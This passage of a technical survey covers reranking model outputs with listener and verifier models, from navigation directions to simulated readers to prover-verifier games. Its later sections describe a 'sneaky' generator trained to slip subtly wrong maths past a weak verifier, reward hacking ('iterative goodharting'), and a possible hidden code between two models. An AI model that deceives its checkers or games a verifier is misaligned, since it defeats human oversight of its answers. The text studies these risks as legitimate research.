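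Three models wrote directions through photorealistic simulations of real buildings: a fine-tuned GPT-2 and two smaller networks, an LSTM (an older design that reads text in order) and a Transformer (the design behind current language models). People followed the directions for 75 routes. The main score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely a person's path matched the intended one. Directions written by people scored 71.0, and those from the best model scored 49.4.

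To find the cause of the gap, Zhao and colleagues replaced one half of the system at a time with a human:

1. To test search capability, they put a human-written instruction in the candidate pool and let the generator choose by its own probabilities. If the generator had only lacked a good candidate, its score should rise sharply.
2. To test pragmatic capability, they kept the generator's own 11 candidates and used human listeners to rank them. If the generator had been choosing badly, this should raise the score.

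| Generator | Alone | With a human-written candidate | With a human listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 37.7 | 44.4 | 72.9 |
| LSTM | 45.3 | 46.5 | 76.2 |
| Transformer | 49.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 |

Better choosing helped far more than better candidates. In the last column, with a human listener, all three generators did slightly better than the people who wrote the original directions, so good candidates must already have been in the pool. The small gains in the middle column are weaker evidence, because the generator was still choosing and a poor chooser may miss the best candidate.

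The figures in that column may be somewhat too high. Only one person evaluated each instruction, and Zhao and colleagues note that people sometimes guess the right path despite a misleading instruction, so a winning candidate isn't necessarily clear. But lucky guesses are unlikely to explain a gain of 26 to 35 points.

Vedantam and colleagues had concluded the opposite about their bird captions, where sampling seemed to be the bottleneck. Differences between the tasks may explain this. A bird caption needs to mention one distinctive feature, which the generator might rarely do, while directions can contain all the right landmarks and still be wrong about a single turn. Anyone building a reranker should therefore run this test on their own task before adding candidates or improving the listener.

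### Why ten listeners can be better than one

Zhao and colleagues found that the problem was how the generator chose among its outputs, so they used navigation agents to choose instead. These agents are models trained to follow directions through the same simulated buildings. Using a single agent, VLN-BERT, made two of the three generators perform worse. The scores below use the same 0 to 100 scale.

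| Listener model | GPT-2 | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 45.3 | 49.4 |
| One VLN-BERT | 38.9 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| Ten EnvDrop-CLIP agents | 37.8 | 53.1 | 57.3 |
| Ten recurrent VLN-BERT agents | 43.4 | 56.4 | 54.2 |

The single agent probably had trouble because it was trained on directions written by people. When used for reranking, it had to judge directions written by models, which may be ungrammatical, wrong or just different in style. When people and VLN-BERT followed the same human-written directions, their paths had a similarity of 65.4. With directions from the three generators, the similarity fell to between 43 and 52.

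Zhao and colleagues therefore trained *ensembles* of ten agents, each on a different random 90% of the data and from a different random starting point. To score a candidate, every agent tries to follow it several times in the simulator. The score is the average similarity between their paths and the intended one:

score(u) = (1 / KM) · Σ Ψ(path taken, intended path)

Here u is the candidate, K is the number of agents, M is the number of attempts each agent makes, and Ψ is the similarity of two paths. The sum covers all KM attempts. An agent that walks most of the route but misses the last door gets partial credit, which an exact-match score would not give.

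The ensemble rows in the table use different agents from the single-agent row, so the comparison isn't quite fair. In a separate test that used the same kind of agent for both, an ensemble of ten still did significantly better than a single agent.

The paper's abstract reports an 11% improvement in guiding people, which matches the result for the GPT-2 generator with ten recurrent VLN-BERT agents. The share of people who finished within three metres of the destination rose from 36.0% to 46.7% (from 27 to 35 of 75 routes). With the same listeners, the LSTM gained four routes and the Transformer lost two. Path similarity rose for all three generators, but only the LSTM's gain was significant at the 5% level. The best score, 57.3, closed 36% of the gap between the Transformer and human writers.

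Averaging several listeners makes it less likely that a bad candidate will win because one listener overrates it. If ten listeners make unrelated mistakes, most of the mistakes cancel out. If they make the same mistake, the average contains it too. Write a for the variance of the error that all the listeners share and b for the variance of the error peculiar to each one. The variance of the average's error is then

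a + b/K

and adding listeners reduces only the second term.

Suppose that people can follow candidate A 80% of the time and candidate B 60% of the time, and that a listener's estimate for each candidate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 points. One listener will wrongly prefer B about 24% of the time. Averaging the estimates of ten listeners with independent errors reduces this to about 1%. But if half of the error variance is shared by all the listeners, the average of ten will still favor B about 17% of the time, and the average of a thousand about 16%.

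The ten agents in each ensemble used the same architecture, and any two of them shared about nine-tenths of their training examples. None had learned from model-written directions. One generator told people to "walk past the bed and wait by the two chairs" when the destination was next to some chairs outdoors. If all ten agents have learned to stop at the nearest chairs, they will agree on any such instruction, whether or not a person following it would go to the right ones.

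The results suggest that this kind of shared error was large. Even the better ensemble for each generator achieved only 16% to 36% of the gain a human listener achieved from the same candidates. Combining different kinds of agent might help more than adding copies of one kind. Zhao and colleagues call for listeners that can handle model-written text, and released their instructions and human results, which other researchers can use to test such listeners.

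### Where a listener and a reader part ways

The navigation agents that Zhao and colleagues used may have had an advantage over the people following the directions. The 75 test routes ran through buildings that appeared in the agents' training data, while the people were probably seeing them for the first time. "Stop by the dining table" may be enough for an agent that has been through the dining room many times. The study doesn't measure how much this mattered.

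Reconstructors can have a similar advantage. If most expensive restaurants in the training data have high ratings, a reconstructor can guess the rating from the price, so a candidate that omits the rating scores only slightly lower. Language models also tend to be overconfident as listeners. *On the Same Wavelength?* found that their guesses about a clue were generally more concentrated than people's. A model may therefore treat a clue as unambiguous when people disagree about what it means.

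A listener can also succeed without using much of the text. *Navigating the Nuances* (2024) altered the directions given to navigation agents and found that some of their predictions stayed the same. An agent might walk down a corridor because corridors usually lead somewhere, regardless of the directions. It would reach many destinations and seem competent, but it would be useless for choosing between candidate texts because it would give them all nearly the same score.

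*NavBind* (2026) offers a way to check for this. It builds pairs of directions that are identical up to a fork in the route and then call for different branches. The agent's surroundings and history are the same in both cases, so only the directions indicate which branch to take. The test compares the probability the agent assigns to each branch under each set of directions. A developer could run a similar check before using any listener model, by changing a crucial detail in a candidate and seeing whether the listener's behaviour changes.

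A listener can also fail in the opposite way, by misinterpreting text that people find easy. *Memory-Maze* (2024) tested a navigation system on directions that people gave for guiding blind pedestrians. The directions varied in wording and contained errors, especially when people gave them from memory, and the system did poorly. A person may recover from such an error, for example by noticing that a later landmark doesn't fit the turn they just took. A reranker whose listener can't recover would reject directions with harmless errors. It might also give little credit for an extra landmark that would help a lost reader.

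### Recent generators and the people who test them

Newer instruction generators are much better, but researchers have often tested them on other models. *VTInstructor* (2026) had a single navigation agent follow directions from several sources. The agent succeeded 63.3% of the time with directions from VTInstructor's generator and 61.6% with directions written by people. The paper cautions that results from one agent cannot show that the generated directions are better than human ones.

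That agent had its lowest success rate, 21.7%, when it followed directions from Claude Opus 4.6, a large general-purpose model. Claude may have described the routes badly, or it may have used a style the agent wasn't used to, as happened to the agents in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Having people follow the same directions would distinguish these explanations.

*GoViG* (2025) had 21 people rate from 1 to 6 how well the directions matched the route, but only two navigation agents followed them. These ratings can't show whether a person would get lost. *GROKE* (2026) has an agent assess directions using map data instead of pictures. It uses two sets of 700 human-written directions that people had already followed in Street View, reaching the destination 86% of the time with one set and 84% with the other. Researchers can use these results to compare a new listener with people without recruiting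 more participants.

The recent experiments with human listeners use reference games and train the generator instead of reranking its output. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained one generator to be understood and another to be understood at low cost. Human listeners responded faster to the second generator, with both photographs and abstract tangram shapes.

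*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trained generators with different kinds of feedback from machine listeners. One of these listeners estimates where a person would look while working out which object a phrase refers to. Generators trained with its feedback came closer to human performance than the model they started from. A variant trained without the gaze estimates did well with the machine listener but worse with people.

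## Language models that play a particular reader

An explanation that helps a doctor may be useless to her patient. When developers know who will read an answer, they can adapt the listener model to that audience without changing the generator. Researchers have done this by restricting the listener's training data, by biasing the listener towards certain topics, and by prompting a large language model to play a reader described in a short profile.

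### Training a listener on less

*Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023) restricts each listener model's training data to one domain. The listener reads a description and picks the matching photograph from six similar ones. The descriptions come from written chats in which pairs of people worked out which pictures they had in common. The researchers sorted the photographs into five domains with little shared vocabulary: appliances, food, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and vehicles. They trained one listener per domain from scratch, so that it learned only from that domain. On average, listeners picked the right photograph 83% of the time in their own domain and 19% in the others, compared with 17% for guessing.

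A listener trained on only one domain can rank candidates only if some of them contain words from its training. If a listener trained only on food is given ten descriptions of a motorcycle, all in the vocabulary of vehicles, it will assign the target a probability of about one in six each time, and the reranker will choose almost at random. In the paper's example, the picture comes from the food domain and the listener was trained only on indoor scenes. The description that works mentions bookshelves and leaves out the food, which a generator would seldom do unprompted.

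The researchers thought it inefficient to generate and rank many candidates, so they steered the generator instead. For each listener, they trained a *simulator*, a model that predicts which picture that listener will pick. If the simulator predicts a wrong pick, the method adjusts the generator's internal state, but not its weights, and generates a new description. The descriptions moved towards the listener's domain, and the listener picked the right picture more often.

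Both players were models, though, and hardly any adult knows as little about vehicles as these listeners did. A real layperson knows a lot about most subjects but lacks particular terms and ideas, and it would be much harder to choose training data that leaves out exactly those.

A large language model has already been trained on text about almost everything, so it is also too late to restrict its training data. In *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal wanted a listener model that didn't know the answer to a trivia question and had to judge a reply by how confident it sounded. They told the model to ignore what it knew, but it followed this instruction poorly. So they replaced the answer in each reply with a placeholder, which left the listener model with only the tone and the surrounding details. This method can hide a name or a date, but not a doctor's understanding of an X-ray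 report.

### Giving the listener its own interests

In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fit listener models to audiences who want to know why an image classifier gave a certain output. An explanation is a short list of claims about the image, each marked true or false. For a chest X-ray, edema (excess fluid) might be marked true and pneumothorax (collapsed lung) false. The listener model reads the list without seeing the image and guesses the classifier's output.

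They rank candidate explanations by

score = fidelity + α · utility

Fidelity is the share of claims that are correct about the image. A correct negative claim can count for less than a correct positive one, because listing things an image doesn't show is easy. Utility rises with the probability the listener assigns to the classifier's actual output, and α sets how much the listener counts. Teneggi and colleagues simulated listeners with different priors over topics and different levels of technical knowledge. Changing the listener changes an explanation's utility but not its fidelity.

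In this invented example, utility is simply the listener's probability of guessing correctly, and α is 1.

| Explanation | Fidelity | Utility for a doctor | Utility for a patient | Doctor's score | Patient's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | **1.9** | 1.3 |
| Plain | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | **1.6** |

The patient gets the plain explanation when α is above 0.25. Below that, the small loss of fidelity outweighs the large gain in understanding, so both readers get the technical explanation.

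Teneggi and colleagues use the ranking to train the generator. Ranking eight explanations, for example, yields 28 pairs of a better and a worse text. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then makes the better text in each pair more probable and the worse text less so. Next they retrain the listener on the new explanations and repeat the cycle. The retraining reflects how people also learn from the explanations they read. But it could lead to a private code between the two models, in which the generator mentions a true but irrelevant detail whenever the classifier gives a certain output. The fidelity term wouldn't prevent this, since the detail is true.

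A test with people would expose such a code. In one run by Teneggi and colleagues, people identified birds better from the adapted explanations. However, the test used species on which the listener models did well, so it gives little evidence about whether the adapted explanations would also help people with species on which the models do poorly.

### Describing the reader in a prompt

Putting a reader's profile in the prompt requires no training. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (Wen, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses profiles to adapt explanations of fact-checks. Each profile gives a reader's age, gender, education, news habits and interests, and how much the reader relies on deliberation, intuition and considering opposing evidence.

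For each claim, a language model writes four explanations. One states the verdict with only as much support as it needs, another goes through the evidence source by source, another focuses on the reasoning, and the last uses everyday language. A second model checks that all four are accurate and differ in style. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, then plays the reader and picks one.

The model's pick depends heavily on the order of the explanations. When Wen and colleagues reshuffled the four explanations and asked again, the model repeated its choice only 59% of the time. They therefore show the explanations in four orders, so that each appears once in every position, and accept one only if the model picks it at least three times. They compared this rule with others on 30 claims, with three profiles per claim.

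| Rule for accepting a pick | Cases with a pick | Same pick in a further order | Pairs of readers with different picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 100% | 59% | 34% |
| Two out of two | 64% | 67% | 32% |
| Three out of four | 77% | 71% | 46% |
| Four out of four | 31% | 82% | 33% |

The last column shows how much the profile matters. With a single order, two readers of the same claim usually got the same explanation, perhaps because a model biased towards one position tends to pick that position for every reader. The three-out-of-four rule removes much of this position effect, but the picks differed for only 46% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, either the same explanation suited both readers or their profiles had little effect on the model's choice.

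Showing the reader this pick would be reranking, which Wen and colleagues include as a baseline. Their main system instead trains a small model to write a new version for each profile. Three language models, each playing the reader, compared the new version with the reranked one. On average, the new version won 82% of the comparisons that had a winner, which excludes the 27% to 38% in which a judge's choice changed when the order of the two versions was switched. Reranking also had only four candidates to choose from.

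The profile does change the text in ways that other models can detect. The judge models picked the version written for the right profile over one written for a randomly chosen other profile in 75% of the comparisons with a winner. But no real readers took part, and Wen and colleagues leave human data to future work. The result could reflect a stereotype shared by the writer and judge models. In one example, a postgraduate who reports relying on intuition gets a single sentence of explanation about carbon dioxide, while a woman with a secondary education or less who reports relying on deliberation gets two paragraphs. It is unknown whether such people would want those texts or understand them better.

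### One procedure from start to finish

Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, did test a prompted audience against people. In one of their eight scenarios, a teenager is on a date at a shopping mall. The girl comes out of a changing room in a black denim jacket and asks what he thinks. He thinks it looks bad on her, but he wants her to enjoy the date. GPT-4 finds him something to say in five steps:

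1. **Collect advice.** GPT-4 suggests three ordinary pieces of advice and one unorthodox piece, which in this case is to compliment the joy the jacket brings her and not the jacket.
2. **Write candidates.** The four pieces of advice, taken singly or in pairs, make ten combinations. GPT-4 writes three messages for each, giving 30 candidates.
3. **Describe the audience.** GPT-4 lists the people whose reactions matter, describes each one's point of view, writes a question to ask them and gives each a weight. For a product launch, the list might include media outlets.
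4. **Compare candidates in pairs.** GPT-4 plays each audience in turn, reasons about two messages and picks one or calls a tie. Liu and colleagues use pairs because models often fail to separate similar candidates when they rate them one at a time.
5. **Count the wins.** A win is worth 1 and a tie 0.5, weighted by audience. The candidate with the highest total is the one to send.

The comparisons take a lot of computation. Thirty candidates make 435 pairs, and Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 repeat each comparison three times, for a total of 1,305 calls per audience. An earlier attempt to combine three pieces of advice in one message did worse, because GPT-4 included all three and the messages became long and disjointed.

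To evaluate the choices, 652 people in the UK gave 12,180 ratings, about 20 per message. They rated from 0 to 10 how each message would affect the communicator's goal. For the jacket, 10 meant the comment would make them enjoy the date a lot more. In the table, agreement is the share of pairs that GPT-4 and the average human ratings put in the same order. Guessing would give 50%.

| Scenario | Agreement | Average candidate | Chosen candidate |
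|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing secrets | 78% | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Product launch | 67% | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Marriage argument | 65% | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Barista | 64% | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Plane crash | 63% | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Bargaining | 53% | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| White lie on a date | 43% | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Dating app | 41% | 5.4 | 5.1 |

Across the eight scenarios, agreement averaged 59% and choosing added 0.7 points. Choosing helped in the five scenarios where agreement was above 60%, but in the other three a random candidate would have done slightly better. Noisy ratings are unlikely to explain the poor results, because when Liu and colleagues split the raters into halves, the two halves' ratings were closely related, with an estimated reliability of 0.82. GPT-4 was apparently bad at judging what people want to hear on a date.

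In the bargaining scenario, GPT-4 failed mostly because it favoured messages that offered to promote a craftsman's work on social media in return for a discount. People gave those messages an average of 5.6, against 6.2 for the rest. Without them, agreement rose to 69% and the chosen message scored 6.6. Liu and colleagues removed these messages after seeing the results, so the analysis explains this failure but doesn't show how to prevent others.

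In all of these ratings, the raters judged whether a message would get the communicator what he wanted, not whether it would be understood. In the jacket scenario, he wants to hide his opinion, so a listener model that had to recover that opinion would give its lowest scores to the most successful compliments. Like GPT-4, the raters were also responding as if they were in the situation.

### Training on a sceptical listener's reactions

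The trivia listener in *LACIE* has a task closer to checkability, because it either accepts or rejects each reply. A good reply makes it accept a correct answer or reject an incorrect one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues rank the possible outcomes as follows:

| Answer | Listener's decision | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accept | Best |
| Incorrect | Reject | Best |
| Correct | Reject | Worse |
| Incorrect | Accept | Worst |

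A generator wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, played the listener and gave each reply a probability of acceptance. Replies above the median probability, 0.66, counted as accepted. Comparing replies to the same question produced about 14,000 training pairs for DPO.

People then decided whether to accept answers to trivia questions, without the listener model's involvement. They accepted 47% fewer incorrect answers from the trained generator than from the original, and about as many correct ones. If they had accepted 30 incorrect answers from the original, for example, they would accept about 16 from the trained generator. The trained generator hedged more when it was unsure and gave more detail when it was right. It also said "I don't know" more often where it was likely to be wrong, which may account for part of the drop in accepted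 incorrect answers.

This is good evidence that a model's reactions can stand in for people's, at least when both can judge only by a reply's tone. But a reranker can't copy the method directly, because ranking the outcomes requires knowing which answers are correct, and that isn't known for a new request. The reranker would need a separate estimate of correctness, since keeping the reply its listener was most likely to accept would favour the most confident-sounding one, right or wrong.

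### Is the model a competent reader?

A prompted model has to be a reasonable reader in general before it can play a particular one, and on average it often is. *On the Same Wavelength?* collected 40 human guesses for each of 100 clues in a number-guessing game. In most of the model families tested, the best model's average guesses had a correlation above 0.9 with people's.

The researchers suspect that the models' overconfidence limits how much pragmatic reasoning can improve their guesses. Taking into account what else the speaker might have said had made little difference. To find out why, the researchers swapped in alternative clues from stronger or weaker models, but Qwen3 32B's average error stayed between 9.9 and 10.1 points whichever model supplied them. That rules out poor alternatives as the main problem and leaves the listener's own distribution as the most likely cause. The test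 covered only guessing from clues, not choosing which clue to give.

Overconfidence could hurt a reranker too. Suppose 60% of readers would understand candidate A and 90% would understand candidate B. With accurate estimates, B's advantage in log L is 0.41. An overconfident listener model might estimate 97% for A and 98% for B, which keeps them in the right order but reduces B's advantage to 0.01. A slight difference in the generator's probabilities, or a small error by the listener, could then determine which candidate is chosen.

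A listener may also understand clues better than other readers would when the same model wrote them. Qwen3 32B had both written and reranked the clues, and they helped it more than they helped people, so the researchers also had a model from another family guess from them. The table uses the clues that Qwen wrote after reasoning step by step.

| Who guesses | Average error, Qwen's reranked clues | Average error, human clues |
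|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama3 70B | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 11.6 | 9.0 |

Llama did about equally well with both sets, so a listener from another model family seems safer. However, Llama's guesses still make Qwen's clues look better than people's guesses do.

*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* gives further reasons not to assume that a model can judge what it reads. The models it calls "listeners" decide whether a text is appropriate, which is closer to a critic's job than to working out what the text means. One test uses questions with a false premise, like "How old is the current king of France?", and asks the model whether a reply accepts the premise, rejects it or is unclear. Mistral-7B judges such replies better than it writes them, but on one set of questions its judgments were right only a little over 30% of the time, about as often as guessing among the three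 labels would be.

Stronger models are sometimes worse at judging text than at writing it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no errors when choosing between pairs of words such as "a" and "the" to complete a sentence, but were 14 and 18 points less accurate when judging completed sentences. GPT-4.1 was 28 points worse at judging logical conclusions than at completing them.

A reranker is also less useful if the model judging the answers makes mistakes on the same questions as the model writing them. On one set of false premises, GPT-4o had answered correctly in 97% of the cases it judged correctly, but in only 3% of those it misjudged. Using GPT-4o both to write and to judge answers would then help least where its answers are bad. The pattern was reversed when the task was to choose between words. The paper used one prompt per task and recommends validating a judge separately for every task.

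### Why preference needs its own score

Most of these simulated readers output preferences. In Balepur and colleagues' experiments with step-by-step plans, people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them, so even a simulated reader that predicted preferences perfectly would have the same problem.

The prompt in the fact-checking study mixes understanding with acceptance. The model has to choose the explanation that the reader would prefer "to help them understand and accept" the verdict. But a reader can accept a verdict because the explanation is short and sounds sure, without being able to say what the evidence was, or understand the explanation perfectly and still reject the verdict. We can't tell from a single choice whether the explanation would help the reader understand the verdict or only accept it.

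Wen and colleagues measure preference and accuracy separately, which changes their ranking of models. Averaged over the three judges, Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites beat the original explanation in 85% of comparisons, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's in 81%. But only 83% of Claude's rewrites passed a check for factual accuracy, compared with 93% of Gemini's. When a rewrite must be both accurate and preferred to count, Gemini leads by 75% to 70%. Language models performed the accuracy check, so these figures are approximate.

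Developers could treat comprehension the same way. They could ask the simulated reader questions about the text, to be answered from the text alone, and ask separately which version the reader would like best. If they averaged the two scores, a well-liked answer could win even if fewer readers understood it. Suppose 90% of readers understand candidate A and 40% prefer it, while 60% understand B and 80% prefer it. B has the higher average, 70 to 65, but A wins if at least 80% of readers must understand an answer before preference counts.

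## Critics trained to check whether an answer is correct

An answer can be easy to understand and still be wrong, so a reranker may also need a verifier to estimate whether it is correct. People make the same judgment when they decide whether to trust a solution.

In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong generator learns to write solutions that a much weaker verifier can check. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Anil and colleagues, in which the generator sends one message and the verifier decides based on that message. Anil and colleagues tried this only on toy problems. In July 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied it to school maths with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, then tested whether people could also check the solutions.

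Their method trains the generator, so it isn't reranking. But it also produces a verifier, which they tested for reranking.

### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. The generator's solution to problem x is g(x), and the verifier v outputs 1 to accept a solution and 0 to reject it.

- *Completeness*: for every problem x, g(x) is correct and v(x, g(x)) = 1.
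- *Soundness*: for every generator g′ of the same family and every problem x, if g′(x) is incorrect then v(x, g′(x)) = 0.

A verifier must both accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones, since it could meet either requirement alone by accepting or rejecting everything. The second requirement, soundness, must hold even against a generator whose wrong answers are designed to be accepted. Kirchner and colleagues require soundness only against generators of the same family, because they wanted to know whether one system can rely on another of a given size and design, and a wider guarantee would be harder to achieve.

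They prove that both properties hold exactly when the game is in an equilibrium where the verifier commits to a strategy and the generator makes its best response. The proof assumes a generator that can produce any solution, which no language model can. In practice, they look for approximate versions of the properties, with a generator that is usually right and usually accepted, and a verifier that seldom accepts wrong solutions from attackers with a limited training budget.

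### A round of training

The problems were those in GSM8K plus 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT had generated. The generator and verifier trained on separate halves of them. Both models began with light training on human-written maths. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the generator's *pretraining compute*, the computation used in a model's initial training on raw text.

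Each round has four steps:

1. Collect solutions from the starting generator and from the generators of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
2. Train a fresh verifier to score the correct solutions above the incorrect ones.
3. Train a fresh generator against that verifier. A prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the *helpful* role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the *sneaky* role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
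4. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and begin again.

The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw as a "study aid" and warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, gives two examples of sneaky solutions to the same problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A solution from the first round works out Shawna's age correctly but then claims that 5 × 9 is 36. A solution from the third round calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

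For step 2, the verifier gives each solution a score V, which can be any number. For a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, the loss is

loss = −log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)) + c · V²

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the correct solution leads by 2 points, the first term is 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the term is 2.13. Only the difference matters to that term, so the verifier could add 100 to every score for one problem without changing it. The second term, with a small constant c, prevents this by pulling scores towards zero. A reranker doesn't need the correction, since it only ever compares candidates for the same request.

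For step 3, the generator writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role. V′ is a solution's score minus the batch average, and the main reward is

R = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role
R = −V′ if V′ > 0 and it doesn't
R = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

Correct solutions fit the helpful role and incorrect ones fit the sneaky role. With invented scores for four solutions, whose average is 0.5, the rewards come out like this:

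| Solution | V | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| B, incorrect | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, correct | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D, incorrect | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, C earns less than B even though C is correct, because the verifier finds C less convincing than average. This breaks the proof's condition that any solution that fits the role must earn more than any that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues broke the condition on purpose, to push the generator towards convincing text first.

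They also tried a reward that meets the condition. A solution that fits its assigned role, helpful or sneaky, earns the verifier's score, and any other solution gets a flat penalty. Training went worse than under the main reward. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, which let the verifier learn to recognise the style instead of checking the maths. A tiny classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions throughout this training, whereas under the main reward the same kind of classifier was close to chance by the last round. Any verifier trained on good answers from one source and bad answers from another could learn the same shortcut.

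### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors at most 45 seconds to judge each solution as correct or incorrect, without a calculator, scratch paper or ChatGPT. Half the solutions from each model were correct. Nobody worked for more than four hours, to limit practice and fatigue. The campaign produced 15,983 judgements. Kirchner and colleagues dropped four contractors whose results were no better than chance.

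For comparison, OpenAI trained another generator for correctness alone. Its accuracy rose well above the starting model's, but its solutions became longer, worked through the same question several times, and were largely unintelligible late in training. The contractors took longer to judge these solutions correctly and made more mistakes, nearly twice as many according to OpenAI. The decline was worst on problems the generator could not reliably solve, where readers most need to be able to check the answer.

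| Solutions from | Generator's accuracy | People's accuracy in 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Lowest | High |
| Correctness-only training | Highest | Much lower |
| Helpful role, last round | About halfway between | Same as for the starting model |

Over the rounds of the game, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and faster. By the end they did about as well as they had with the starting model, whose style came from human-written derivations. The game therefore kept solutions legible while the generator became more accurate, but it didn't make them easier to check than they were at the start. This result is useful for training a generator, but it is weaker support for the idea that choosing solutions by a verifier's score would improve on an ordinary model's writing.

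Length probably caused some of the damage from correctness-only training. A solution that works the problem three times may be sound throughout and still take longer to read than the 45 seconds contractors had, and they were told they might not have time for everything. With five minutes per solution, the gap might have been smaller.

The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch comes from a separate pilot, which deserves much less weight. Its ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have distorted the results. Fatigue could explain why the solutions became harder to catch, but practice can't, because it would have made later rounds easier. The paper's abstract reports this finding beside the main result without the caveat.

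### How weak the verifier should be

The verifier's size changed the outcome a good deal. Kirchner and colleagues varied its pretraining compute relative to the generator's.

| Verifier's relative compute | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | Unstable training, weak generator, garbled solutions |
| 10⁻³ to 10^−1.8 (about 1/60) | Helpful role improves over the rounds, and the sneaky role needs longer to succeed |
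| 1 | Accurate generator, poor legibility, no gain in the verifier's robustness |

With the smallest verifier, one solution to the problem about Shawna's father opened with many sentences about defining "useful concepts" and ended with an answer of 385 dollars. A verifier that weak may be unable to check school maths, so the generator learns whatever wording scores well. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that when the two models are the same size, the generator in its sneaky role can more easily anticipate the verifier's mistakes. However, they tuned the mix of old and new solutions only for the 10⁻³ verifier size, so they can't rule out that better settings would have worked at the other sizes.

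The reason an equal-sized verifier doesn't encourage legible writing may be simpler. If it can follow an obscure but correct solution, it won't score that solution lower for being obscure. A weaker verifier has trouble following a solution that skips steps, so it is less certain the solution is correct and gives it a lower score. If this is right, the score reflects legibility only because the verifier has limits, and those limits have to resemble a human reader's.

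The main human test covered only the verifier with a thousandth (10⁻³) of the generator's compute. The human results for the verifier equal in size to the generator come from the flawed pilot, and nobody tested people on solutions produced with verifiers of sizes in between. The ratio worked for 2024 models on school maths, but it may not work for other models or harder subjects, where a thousandth of the generator's compute might be too little to check answers.

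Larger verifiers were also harder to mislead. Kirchner and colleagues trained new generators only in the sneaky role to test how long each verifier could resist being misled. With a verifier at 10⁻², no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. At 10⁻³, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until the fourth round. However, a verifier that is too large may stop rewarding clear writing.

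### Using the verifier to rerank

*Balanced best-of-n* is the part of the study that directly tests reranking. Kirchner and colleagues sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem from the helpful generator and built pools of n solutions, half correct and half incorrect. They had the verifier score every solution in each pool and recorded how often the top-scoring one was correct. Random choice would be correct 50% of the time at every n. Without the balancing, a verifier would look better just because the generator had improved and most of the pool was correct.

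When the pool of solutions is large, a verifier flaw that hardly affects average accuracy can determine which solution a reranker shows. Suppose that one incorrect solution in 100 contains something that leads the verifier to score it above every correct one. In a pool of two, with one incorrect solution, the reranker picks the incorrect one 1% of the time. In a pool of 200, with 100 incorrect solutions, it picks an incorrect one about 63% of the time, because at least one of them is likely to contain the misleading feature.

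Verifiers from later rounds chose correctly more often, so training against sneaky solutions seems to improve a verifier for selection. But this test measured only correctness. Kirchner and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the solutions the verifier picked, so it is unknown whether its top choice is also the easiest to check.

A verifier trained to check correctness may not favor understandable answers. Its training pairs always contain one correct and one incorrect solution, so they don't train it to score a clear correct solution above an obscure one. If it does so anyway, that is a by-product of the verifier's limited ability. A developer who wants answers that are both correct and understandable could use the verifier to discard candidates that are probably wrong, then have a listener model choose among the rest.

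### Rewarding the score alone

The roles matter. In a variant that Kirchner and colleagues call *iterative goodharting*, the generator had no role, and its reward was simply the verifier's score, whether or not its solutions were correct. Each round ended once the generator's accuracy had fallen below 20%, when it was writing mostly wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Those solutions then went into the next verifier's training, so overoptimisation served as a source of hard examples.

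The verifiers became somewhat more robust. The generator generally needed more steps to break each new one, and the verifiers' choices in balanced best-of-n improved. They withstood attacks from the other two rewards for longer in some cases but not in others. However, people judged solutions from the three rounds about equally well, which suggests that a verifier can improve at its own task without making the generator's solutions easier for people to check. That comparison also comes from the flawed pilot, so it can't rule out a gain in legibility.

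### The legibility tax

In the main experiment, the generator gained only about half as much accuracy as it would have from training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the generator's accuracy at roughly 60%, compared with 80% under correctness-only training.

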